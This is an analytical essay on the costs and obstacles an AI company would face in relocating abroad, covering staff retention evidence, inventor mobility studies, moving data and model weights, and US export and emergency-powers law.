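A company can decide by itself where to build its next data centre, but to move its research abroad, it needs hundreds of people to agree to go at about the same time. Staff can also leave one by one while the company stays put. Each of them needs only one good offer, and AI researchers change employers often. No leading American AI company has tried to move its research staff to another country, so evidence on how many would go has to come from other employers.

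### When an employer moves

In June 2019 the US Department of Agriculture announced that it would move most jobs at two research agencies from Washington, D.C., to Kansas City. Staff had about four months to decide. About 75% of those affected declined to move and left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020).

GAO, Congress's auditor, tracked the consequences in *Agency Relocations* (2022). By July 2020 each agency had about 150 permanent staff, down from more than 300 in 2016. One agency, which employs mostly economists, published half as many research reports and journal articles in fiscal 2020 as in fiscal 2018, Government Executive (2023) reported. It kept up only the outlook reports that the law requires. The other agency, which funds research, lost seven of its eight budget staff in a year, and the first payments on one type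 of grant went out about two months late.

Both agencies had largely recovered their size and output two years after the move, helped by remote work. By then, 66% of staff at one and 79% at the other had worked there for two years or less. An AI company might not have two years to rebuild, because in Gan's model of the race the labs reach the finish in 18 months.

The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, did no better when it moved its headquarters from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado. Of the 176 people it told to move, 41 (23%) accepted, according to Western Livestock Journal's *GAO report details BLM staffing issues after relocation*.

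The European Medicines Agency (EMA) kept far more of its staff when Brexit forced it out of London. About a quarter chose not to follow it to Amsterdam, according to pharmaphorum's *EMA counts the cost of Brexit in lost staff and narrower workload*. How many would move depended heavily on the city. Before the EU chose one, the agency asked its staff about 19 candidate cities. It would have kept up to 81% of staff in the most popular city but well under 30% in some others, and it warned that it could not function at that level.

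EMA's staff came from all over the EU, so many had already moved country for work. The civil servants in Washington could often find another government job without moving house. AI researchers in San Francisco could likewise stay where they are, since several rivals nearby would hire them. But an AI company can offer much larger bonuses than a government department, and its staff may hold shares that they would lose by resigning. For a move abroad, between a quarter and three quarters of staff seems a reasonable guess, though the share would depend heavily on the destination.

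Bonuses soon become expensive. In the first worked example, moving saved the company $80 million. Paying 80 researchers $1 million each to go would use up that saving before the company covered any other cost of the move.

### Why part of a team is worth less than its share

A company that relocates with half its researchers probably loses more than half of what they could do together. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) measured this kind of loss in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* by studying American inventors whose co-inventors died young. Unlike resignations, these deaths are seldom related to how well the team is doing, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of losing a colleague. Eight years later, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. The effect came from close-knit teams, whose members had grown more valuable to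 each other with experience.

In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their company went bankrupt. But former collaborators often moved to a new employer together, and those who did became more productive.

A partial move is so damaging because it splits up people who work together. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 possible working pairs. If 75 people move, 2,775 of those pairs (56%) move together. If only 25 move, 300 pairs (6%) do. In general, when a share s of the staff moves, roughly s² of the pairs move together. Most of these pairs never work together, so these figures overstate the loss, and a company can reduce it by persuading whole teams to go.

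The researchers with the best offers from rivals also have the least reason to move, and they are likely to be the ones the company most wants to keep. M, the cost of moving, includes all these losses, most of which are separate from the expense of physically relocating people.

### What it takes to move a star abroad

The best international evidence on individuals comes from patents. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used the addresses on American patents to track inventors in eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000. They ranked inventors by how often later patents cited their work and called the top 1% superstars.

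Even among superstars, only 4.6% changed country while they were in the data, which was about 12 years on average. That is roughly four per thousand each year.

To isolate the effect of tax, the researchers compared superstars with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year. Both groups had the same government and economy, but the top rate of income tax applied mainly to the superstars. They estimated that when the share of income superstars keep after tax rises by 1%, the number of superstars in their home country rises by about 0.03% and the number of foreign superstars by about 1% (elasticities of about 0.03 and 1).

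Suppose a country cuts its top tax rate from 60% to 50%. Superstars would then keep 50 cents of each extra euro instead of 40, or 25% more. The average country would keep about 1% more of its own superstars and have 26% more foreign ones.

This does not mean that foreigners care thirty times as much about money. In the model, a person's elasticity for a given country is

α(1 − P),

where α measures how much after-tax income affects the choice, and P is the chance that the person would live there anyway. The estimates put α at about 1.2 for all superstars. Nearly all of them live at home whatever the tax rate, so P is close to 1 there and even a strong taste for money moves few people.

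The same formula gives a rough idea of how much pay it would take to get people to leave. The estimates imply that only 2% or 3% of superstars live outside their home country at any time. If every foreign employer doubled its after-tax pay, that share would rise to 5% or 6%, and at ten times the pay it would reach about 30%. These figures do not come from the paper, and they apply the model to pay changes far larger than the tax changes it was built on.

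The averages hide large differences between countries. The table shows what a cut of ten percentage points in the top tax rate would do in some of them.

| Country | Own superstars kept, per hundred | Foreign superstars gained, per hundred already there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.1 | 18 |
| Japan | 0.2 | 25 |
| Germany | 1.4 | 34 |
| France | 4.4 | 44 |
| Canada | 6.0 | 24 |
| Britain | 8.1 | 27 |

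If the effect is similar in reverse, a ten-point tax rise would lead the United States to lose about one in a thousand of its own superstars, and Britain about eight in a hundred. A warning that talent will leave therefore deserves more attention in Britain than in the United States. The United States is more vulnerable to losing foreign researchers than its own, and AI companies employ many of them.

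Evidence from the United States supports the figure for foreigners. In 1986 Congress cut the top tax rate from 50% to 28%. The number of foreign superstar inventors in the country had been growing by 6.8% a year, and after the cut it grew by 16.4% a year. Among foreign inventors in the top 10% to 25%, whom the cut barely affected, growth fell from 12.7% to 11.3%.

Inventors at multinational companies responded more to tax than other inventors did, perhaps because they could transfer without resigning. But they responded less to the tax rate in a country where their company did much of its research. The location of a company's research seems to influence where people move more than tax does, which would help a company that moved its research bring staff with it.

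### Why moving between states is easier

An American who moves from California to Texas needs no visa or new language and can fly back for the weekend. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) studied such moves among scientists in the top 5% by number of patents, using all US patents filed from 1976 to 2010. For each pair of states, it measured how the flow of scientists changed when the tax gap between them changed. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between states, such as California's technology cluster.

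When after-tax income in one state rises by 1% relative to another, the flow of star scientists towards it eventually rises by 1.8%. The flow is small compared with the number of star scientists already there, so the state's total rises by about 0.4% a year, or 4% over ten years, until relative taxes change again. In Moretti and Wilson's example, New York cuts its top tax rate from 7.5% to 6.85% and gains about three star scientists a year, or 2.6% over ten years.

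They also report that 6.5% of star scientists moved to another state in 2006 alone, well over ten times the yearly rate at which superstars changed country. This comparison is rough, because they say elsewhere that only 6% ever move, which is hard to reconcile with the 2006 figure.

Moves also go in both directions. From 1997 to 2006, about 25 star scientists a year left California for Texas, which has no state income tax, and 26 a year moved the other way, so California had no net loss.

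The corporate tax results show why the avoidable share matters. Some states calculate a company's tax only from its sales in the state, however many people it employs there. In those states, the tax rate had no effect on where star scientists lived. The rate mattered only where moving scientists would have reduced the company's tax bill. California has calculated most large companies' tax only from their in-state sales since 2013, so its corporate tax gives an AI company little reason to move researchers.

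Moretti and Wilson also studied companies with research sites in several states. These companies moved scientists between sites in response to corporate tax but not personal income tax. Scientists who moved to lower their own tax probably changed employers.

### From taxes to safety rules

The tax studies probably overstate how many people would leave over ordinary safety rules, because an income tax takes money from the researcher, while a safety rule mostly costs the employer. If a company has to spend another $10 million a year on testing its models, its researchers have no more reason to leave than before, unless it cuts their pay. Some may even welcome the rule. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047.

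These studies could understate how many researchers would move if a rule stopped the work itself. A researcher who would stay despite a higher tax might emigrate if the government banned large training runs, because a pay rise would not make up for the lost work. AI researchers may also be more mobile than the inventors in these studies. They are often young, many already live outside their home country, and much of their work needs only a laptop and access to someone else's chips.

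### Where AI researchers are going

The United States still attracts more AI researchers than it loses, but the margin is now small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks people outside China who publish AI research, file patents or release models, and counts about 220,000 of them in the United States. Arrivals minus departures fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. These figures are labelled as a 12-month rolling average, which suggests they are monthly. If so, the country gained only about 300 people in 2025.

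The report measures net flow, so some of this fall could come from more people leaving the United States, although the report's summary describes it as a drop in the number moving there. Europe has not gained much from it. Britain's net inflow was 5 on the same measure, France's was close to zero, and Germany lost slightly more people than it gained.

The share of NeurIPS researchers working in China, by contrast, rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the share in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The study, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang for the Carnegie Endowment, covered 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

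Most of the change came from people who never left China, rather than from researchers leaving America. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that in 2025, 57% of the authors had a first degree from China, and 69% of those worked there. Multiplying the two gives 39% of the whole sample, nearly all of China's share. The same calculation for 2022 gives 26%. About half of the increase came from China educating more of the authors, and half from more of those graduates staying.

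This is mostly displacement rather than relocation. A study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford also suggests this, finding that China now produces leading researchers who have never trained or worked abroad (reported in Hsiao, 2026, *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*).

Recruiters counted more than 30 senior AI researchers who left the United States for China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead work on language models at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. The main reasons the researchers cited were pay, the speed at which Chinese industry adopts AI, and the difficulty of settling in the United States, and American safety rules were not among them.

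### Visas, non-competes and offers from rivals

Governments restrict where people can go more often than whether they can leave, although China imposed a travel ban on the founders of the AI company Manus. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers who are abroad. The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. Britain's Global Talent visa cost under £1,000 that year, plus a £1,035 health charge for each year of the stay.

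Even the American fee is small next to a leading researcher's pay. Limits on numbers matter more, because a company cannot avoid them by paying. When companies request more H-1B visas than the yearly cap allows, the government holds a lottery. Microsoft opened an office in Vancouver in 2007 partly to employ people who could not get American visas, so a country's immigration rules can push research jobs abroad regardless of its AI laws.

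California makes it unusually easy to change employers because its law voids non-compete agreements, which stop staff from joining a rival for some time after they leave. If a Californian company announced a move abroad, every rival staying in the state could make offers to its researchers, who could start within days. British courts will enforce a non-compete if its terms are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some London staff from joining rivals for up to a year on full pay. A company might prefer a host country that enforces non-competes, but its staff might be less willing to move there.

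In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and Meta replied that only a few senior people got offers that large. A company could perhaps afford to pay ten researchers that much to move, but paying 500 would cost $50 billion.

Opening an office where researchers already live is often cheaper for an employer than moving them. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office, and it opened its own office in the city for them. Meta hired all three about six months later.

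### How Mistral began

Mistral, the French AI developer, also began with people who changed employers without changing cities. Its three founders all worked in Paris, Arthur Mensch for Google DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix for Meta. They founded the company in spring 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. Several of the 14 people who wrote the paper on Meta's first Llama model later worked at Mistral, so part of a working team moved together, as Baghai and colleagues would predict.

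France gained a national AI company even though Google and Meta kept their Paris offices and moved nothing. A government that wants an AI industry may therefore do better by persuading a dozen people to leave a foreign company's local office than by trying to attract the company itself.

Lighter rules are very unlikely to have attracted Mistral to France, since the EU was drafting the AI Act at the time. Mistral later lobbied to weaken the Act's rules for general-purpose models. By then it had a French team and French investors, which made it harder to leave but gave the French government more reason to listen.

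### If AI does more of the work

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. If that means a company needs fewer people, fewer have to agree to move. Suppose 250 of a company's 1,000 researchers and engineers would go abroad. Today, losing the other 750 might wreck the company. If AI allowed 200 people to do the work of all 1,000, the company could choose those 200 from the 250 willing to move.

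Small teams could achieve a lot even before AI did much of the coding. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, about four months after Lample and Lacroix left Meta, and the paper describing it has 18 authors. Mistral 7B beat a Llama model nearly twice its size on many tests.

There is also evidence that people remain hard to replace. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to its AI. Models have improved a lot since, so the share is probably higher now. Stronger evidence is that companies already using AI heavily for coding still paid more than ever for a few top researchers that summer. AI may make most staff easier to replace while making those who direct it more valuable. The company would then need to move fewer people, but each could demand more for agreeing.

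Compute becomes a bigger obstacle under either view. Programmers can fly to another country, but an AI that writes code needs chips wherever it runs, and a company that relies on it for research needs many more of them. Mistral's history suggests that compute matters a lot. Mistral had excellent researchers from the start, yet it has not matched the best models of the American companies, which have far more money and compute. Its researchers may not be the reason, but we can't separate the effect of chips from that of money or customers by looking at one company.

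Compute is less likely to be the main obstacle to relocating if the company can leave its chips in the US. Two hundred researchers in Toronto could direct AI systems running in Texas over the internet, much as they already do from San Francisco. Most of the company's people would have moved, but the US government would still have leverage over the machines that did most of the company's work.

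## Estimate the cost of moving data, model weights and know-how

Researchers in Toronto who wanted to stop relying on machines in Texas would need their own copies of the model weights and training data. Making those copies is the cheapest part of a move. The originals keep working during the transfer, so the company loses no revenue, whereas it would lose revenue while its chips were in transit. The larger costs come from laws on sending data abroad and from unwritten knowledge.

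### Sending the files

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a good example because anyone can download it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is about 12.5 trillion bits, so a link carrying 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second would send the whole model in about 21 minutes. Moonshot stores each parameter in roughly half a byte. At two bytes each, the file would be 5.6 terabytes and take about 75 minutes.

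Training data takes longer to move, but still less than a day. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes a 44-terabyte public collection of web text containing 15 trillion tokens. Developers still train at this scale. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens.

Cloud companies charge for taking data out. According to Cloudflare's *What is AWS data transfer pricing?*, the price at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, starts at $0.09 per gigabyte and drops to $0.05 beyond the first 150 terabytes in a month. The table applies these prices to both examples and to an imaginary archive of 100 petabytes (100,000 terabytes), which a company with years of video and user records might hold. The transfer times assume the link runs at full speed.

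| What moves | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 100 gigabits a second | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's weights | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 2 minutes | $130 |
| FineWeb | 44 TB | 10 hours | 1 hour | $4,000 |
| Imaginary archive | 100,000 TB | 2.5 years | 3 months | $5 million |

Even $5 million is less than 1% of the cost of shipping the chips from one large site, and a departing customer may not have to pay it. Google, AWS and Microsoft all dropped data-transfer charges for departing customers in 2024, Computer Weekly reported. AWS waives them only for customers who take all their data off its service, so a company that left some data there would still pay. From 12 January 2027 the EU will ban charges for switching cloud provider, though providers may still impose a penalty for ending a contract early, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Switching Under the EU Data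 Act*.

### Sixty hard drives

In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips (Huang and Lin, 2025, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*). The company had rented about 300 servers in a Malaysian data centre. The servers used advanced Nvidia chips, which American export rules make hard to buy in China. The engineers planned to train a model there and take it home.

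Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a total of 4.8 petabytes, on the assumption that each of the 60 drives held 80 terabytes. The 80 terabytes was almost certainly the combined total. The largest hard disks on sale at the time held less than 40 terabytes, and 80 terabytes spread over 60 drives is about 1.3 terabytes each, an ordinary size.

The company used suitcases because sending the 80 terabytes over the internet could have taken months. The transfer would have taken 18 hours at 10 gigabits a second, so the engineers must have expected a much slower connection. At 100 megabits a second, for example, it would have taken 74 days. If the journey took a day, the suitcases carried data at an average of 7.4 gigabits a second.

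The company took more trouble to avoid attention than to move the data. It had rented from the data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check more strictly who was using the chips, the data centre asked the company to use a Malaysian entity instead, and it registered one with three Malaysian directors. The engineers split the drives between four suitcases to make customs officers less suspicious. Malaysia's trade ministry later said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, but that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods there, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

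The engineers took home several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters. This was about 1% as much data as they had brought. The trip shows that a determined company can train abroad without a fast connection. It is weaker evidence about relocation, because the company kept its staff and business in China.

### Laws that follow the users

Data-localisation rules require companies to keep or process certain data inside a country, while transfer rules let data leave if conditions are met. In their simulation of moving AI work, Luo and Yang weigh charges for sending data against the savings, but exclude some regions because of the law. In practice, a company can also break the law and risk a fine, and that risk belongs in the test's p and L.

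*The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) rates national laws on the transfer of personal data from 0 (no rules) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). The EU scores 4. Companies can send personal data from the EU to countries whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate. For other destinations, they usually need safeguards, such as contracts that bind the recipient to European standards, and they remain liable for what happens to the data.

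Kässi and Lehdonvirta put China at 6, which now looks too high because China has exempted many small and routine data transfers since March 2024. But operators of critical infrastructure and companies with very large amounts of personal data must still store that data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad.

Relocating does little to free a company from these laws. The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever a company is based, and China's 2021 privacy law reaches foreign companies in a similar way. If a European company moved to the United States and closed its European offices, it would escape the GDPR for its American users but not for those in the EU. If users in the EU accounted for 60% of its privacy costs, the move would avoid at most 40% of those costs.

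Fines for transferring data unlawfully are far larger than the cost of sending the files. Under the GDPR they can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $800 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A 10% chance of such a fine is an expected cost of $80 million, 20,000 times the cost of sending FineWeb. Meta was fined €1.2 billion for transferring European users' data to the United States.

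A company can sometimes avoid transferring personal data by training a model where the data are and moving only the weights. This is safest when the data contain little about individuals. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous, so privacy law may apply to the weights too.

### Do transfer rules attract data centres?

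Kässi and Lehdonvirta also examined what happened to data centre construction after countries tightened their rules. They used a language model to rate each country's law, checked a large sample by hand, and counted new data centres in 195 countries from 2010 to 2024. They compared more than 60 countries that adopted rules at least as strict as the GDPR's with countries that had not yet done so.

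Countries that tightened their rules gained an average of 0.83 extra data centres a year, but this result is not statistically significant. With a standard error of 1.25, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1.6 a year to a gain of 3.3. In the half of countries with the larger economies, the gain was 1.2 a year, or about 40%, and the estimate was much more certain (the standard error was 0.34). The smaller economies had no measurable gain.

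The rules had no effect on data centres for mining cryptocurrency, which do not depend on personal data. This makes it less likely that the countries that tightened their rules happened to be having a building boom. Nearby countries did not lose data centres, but the researchers could not rule out a shift from farther away, such as the United States to the EU. They also counted buildings rather than capacity, so the extra data centres may be small.

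*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud provider to compare companies that ran only on European data centres with similar companies that ran only on American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing, relative to the American companies. They had not necessarily deleted anything, since their use may only have grown more slowly.

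Kässi and Lehdonvirta reconcile the two findings with a model in which the law requires companies to do a minimum share of their computing locally. If local computing is more expensive, the rule raises the average price a company pays for computing, so the company buys less overall but more of it locally.

Suppose a foreign company uses 100 units of computing to serve Europeans, 20 of them in Europe. A unit costs $1.20 in Europe and $1 elsewhere. A new law raises the share it must do in Europe from 20% to 50%, so its average price rises from $1.04 to $1.10. Suppose its use of computing is inversely proportional to the square of that price, one of the cases the model allows. Its total use then falls to 89 units, but its use in Europe rises from 20 to 45.

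This can't be the whole explanation, because the European companies that Demirer and colleagues studied already did all their computing in Europe. A minimum local share would not have affected them. They cut back because the GDPR made data more expensive to handle, and a company with less data needs less computing. Demirer and colleagues left out multinationals, the companies most likely to have moved data into Europe.

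Both findings can therefore be true. Suppose European companies also start with 100 units, all in Europe, and cut them to 85. Adding the foreign company's 45 units brings computing in Europe to 130 units, up from 120, even though total computing falls from 200 to 174.

The local gain disappears if local computing is too expensive. In this example, once half the computing must be local, a stricter rule would reduce the amount done locally if local computing cost more than three times as much as computing abroad. Small countries may be closer to that threshold because they have fewer customers to share the fixed cost of a data centre, which could explain why they gained nothing.

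A large economy that tightens its transfer rules therefore has little reason to fear losing data centres, and may gain some. Its own companies bear part of the cost, but Demirer and colleagues estimate that their share is small. The GDPR made data about 22% more expensive for the companies they studied, but raised production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data are a small part of what companies spend. For a software company with variable costs of €100 million, that is about €620,000 a year, which would not pay for much of a move. The estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as employing a data protection officer, and any effect on innovation.

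### What people carry in their heads

A company that moved all its files could still lose the knowledge of how to use them. Its researchers know which ideas have failed, which oddities in a training run are harmless, and whom to ask when something breaks. Some of this knowledge is in documents and code, but often only the people who did the work can interpret them.

Before the Malaysian trip, the engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, far longer than the journey took. They knew that major changes would be hard once the data had left China. Huang and Lin do not explain why changes would be hard, but presumably most of the people who understood the data had stayed in Beijing, so the work had to be ready to run without them.

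Jaravel and colleagues studied inventors whose collaborators had died. The inventors presumably kept the notes and files they had shared with those collaborators, yet their work still suffered. A company that moved all its files abroad but only a quarter of its researchers would probably lose more.

Researchers who resign to start a company abroad can use their general skills, but trade secret law forbids them from taking their employer's code or weights. A company that relocates as a whole owns its code and weights, so it can normally take them, unless its government restricts access to the weights.

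Some of what stays behind is easier to replace than the rest. A new team could collect public web text again within weeks, and AI could help it rewrite much of the code. Records of how millions of people used a product would take years to rebuild. To replace the weights, the team would have to repeat the training run, which takes a lot of compute, or start from someone else's model.

### Starting from someone else's model

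Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make this loss much smaller than it used to be. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came close to the best American models when it was released. The testing company Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. Moonshot also published a technical report and details of its training infrastructure, as Mo and Wu noted in *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* (2026), so some of its know-how is public too.

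A team that had to leave its own weights behind could download an open-weight model and improve it. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of extra training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence before Mistral released the weights in October 2026. Mistral had built the model itself, so a team new to it would probably need longer.

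The team would still start behind the leaders. Western analysts used to put Chinese models at least six months behind American ones, though recent releases suggest the gap is smaller. Six months would be a third of the 18-month race in Gan's model. Experienced researchers might catch up faster because they would know which methods worked at their old company, but every rival could start from the same downloaded model.

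Another option is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can reproduce much of the stronger model's behaviour for far less than it cost to develop. It does not provide the original training data or the experience needed to build the next model, so a company that relies on it tends to stay behind the developers it copies. It also requires access to the stronger model, whose developer may forbid distillation and cut off customers it catches doing it.

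## Judge whether the home government can stop the move

The costs of moving compute, staff and files apply only if the home government lets them leave. Exit control means any legal power a home government uses to stop people, hardware, money or technology from leaving. In the test, exit control determines p, the chance that the government blocks or punishes the move, and L, the company's loss if it does.

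Only the product of p and L matters, so a government that probably won't act can still deter a company if the penalty would be large. In the first worked example, the company stood to gain $40 million by moving, before any penalty. It moved because a 10% chance of losing $200 million is an expected loss of only $20 million. Suppose instead that the government could put one 100-megawatt data centre out of service for three months, costing the company nearly $600 million in revenue. A 7% chance of that loss would be enough to keep the company at home.

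### Redwood Research's argument

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argues in an essay that the American president could easily stop a leading AI company from moving abroad, and probably would. It considers a company that wants to be entirely free of the US government and so would have to take its chips, staff, money and technology with it.

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations govern whether a company can send its chips abroad, and the president can tighten them without Congress. The government has already used them against Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. The rules would also make it hard for a company that moved to buy replacement chips, because chip manufacturers need American equipment and software, and the government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied it.

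Redwood Research points to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as the way to stop money and other assets from leaving. The act lets a president block many transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency. Banks, shippers and cloud providers would then break the law by helping the company leave. Foreign banks that do business in the United States would probably refuse to deal with the company, so it might struggle even to pay salaries.

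It would be close to impossible for a leading developer to leave in secret. It would need to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of people, whereas smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time. Nvidia has also built technology that can check where its chips are.

The remaining question is whether the US government has the political will to stop the move. Redwood Research compares the departure of a leading AI company to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House treats American dominance in AI as a matter of national security, and most of the public supports measures to stop the export of powerful models. Redwood Research expects Washington to block even a move to an ally, since Washington has pressed allies before, for example over sanctions on Iran.

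If the argument is right, American AI companies can't use the threat of relocation to bargain with Washington. The government would also be able to stop a company from leaving well before it could take the company over, because a president cannot seize private property without Congress.

The argument applies most strongly to a company that wants complete independence. A company that wants to avoid one tax or one safety rule needs to move only whatever makes it subject to that tax or rule. The government could still use the same powers to stop this smaller move, but it would have less reason to because it would lose less.

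### Chips and export law

The law supports Redwood Research's claim that a company that moves its own chips abroad is exporting them, even if it sells them to nobody. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export rules for the Commerce Department, defines an export in *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) to include taking an item out of the United States "in any manner".

But many exports are legal without a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. A company moving its chips to a close ally such as Canada would therefore probably not need a licence unless the government imposed a new requirement.

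The government can impose a licence requirement in a day. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for particular exports from then on. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

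These letters are meant for specific dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence, and a data centre in Toronto doesn't fit either example well. The department can also impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and these seem to fit better. A company could challenge a letter or an interim control in court, but its chips would probably have to stay where they were until the court ruled.

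### Money and emergency powers

IEEPA has more conditions than Redwood Research's summary suggests. Under the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from outside the United States. An American company that leaves because it dislikes American rules is not obviously a foreign threat. The president would have to argue that the danger was another country gaining control of the technology, which would be easier if the company were moving to the Gulf than to Canada.

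Courts have seldom second-guessed presidents on what counts as an emergency, so this condition may not protect the company much. The president must consult Congress where possible and report to it immediately, but does not need its approval.

Most of the Act's powers also apply only to property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. A company moving abroad would find it hard to avoid dealing in such property, because it would have to buy or rent a site from somebody there, open a foreign bank account and pay foreign suppliers. The president can restrict foreign exchange dealings and the export of currency or securities even without a foreign interest.

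A company that broke such an order would risk a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. Anyone who broke it deliberately could go to prison for up to 20 years, and few executives would risk that to save their company money.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in February 2026, when it ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the president could not use it to impose tariffs. The ruling does little to weaken Redwood Research's argument, because Chief Justice John Roberts listed preventing or prohibiting exports among the powers the Act does grant (quoted in SCOTUSblog, 2026). It is a bigger obstacle to Trump's threatened tax on companies that build data centres abroad, which would probably require Congress. He might still be able to ban some of the same projects on his own.

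### Whether the model weights can leave

Redwood Research says it would be illegal for a departing company to take its intellectual property abroad. Critics reply that no current export rule covers model weights, and they seem to be right about a move to an ally. The rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government rescinded it, while the law firm Mayer Brown describes it as unenforced. If Mayer Brown is right, the government could revive the control just by enforcing it.

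IEEPA is less useful for stopping a transfer of model weights than for stopping a transfer of money. The Act does not let the president restrict exports of "information or informational materials" in any format, and its examples include films, photographs and CD-ROMs. A company could argue that model weights are information too, since they are a file of numbers. No court appears to have decided this.

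The exemption doesn't cover materials that certain export laws already control. If the Commerce Department first put the weights under one of those controls, the company could no longer rely on the exemption. This exception refers to an older export law that Congress largely replaced in 2018, so lawyers could also argue about that. The weights are therefore easiest to move abroad before the government controls them.

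Speed also favours the company. Sending the weights abroad might take only minutes, and officials cannot block a transfer that nobody has reported. If the transfer broke no rule at the time, the government could not easily punish the company later. It could still restrict what the company did next, since export controls can cover transfers from one foreign country to another. The company would also need chips and money to use the weights.

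The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, so a company could probably put its weights beyond export control by publishing them, though this would also give every rival the weights.

### If Washington sells chips to China, would it stop a company leaving?

The Trump administration's policy on chip sales seems to contradict the claim about political will. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports that the administration had eased its restrictions by January 2026, partly because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for it. A government that allows American chips to go to China might not object to an American company moving some to Canada.

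Redwood Research counts this as weak evidence against its view, but sees important differences between selling chips abroad and a company relocating. When Nvidia sells chips abroad, its profits, jobs and taxes stay in the United States. The government can also defend the sales as a way of making other countries depend on American technology. And it can stop the sales later, but it would struggle to make a company that had left come back.

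The best of these replies is that a company is hard to get back once it has left, which gives a government that is unsure about a departure a reason to block it first and decide later. The point about profits is less reassuring, because the company that persuaded the government to relax its rules was American. An AI company that wanted to leave could lobby too, perhaps by offering to keep its data centres and most of its jobs at home.

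The government's threat to block a move must be credible too. Blocking could frighten investors and lead to years of litigation, but it would keep the company in the country, so the government would probably still want to do it when the time came. Once the company has left with everything it needs, punishing it would not bring it back, and the main benefit would be to discourage others. This is a good reason to take exit controls more seriously before a move than after one.

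### Leaving one at a time, or slowly

Neither export law nor IEEPA gives the president a simple way to stop American researchers from taking jobs abroad. IEEPA exempts transactions that are a normal part of travel, including living expenses. Redwood Research accepts that staff can leave, but doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete without their old employer's chips, money and technology.

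That seems right for a company trying to stay at the frontier, though open-weight models have made it less of an obstacle. Even if no company moves, the government might lose the people who know how to build the country's leading models.

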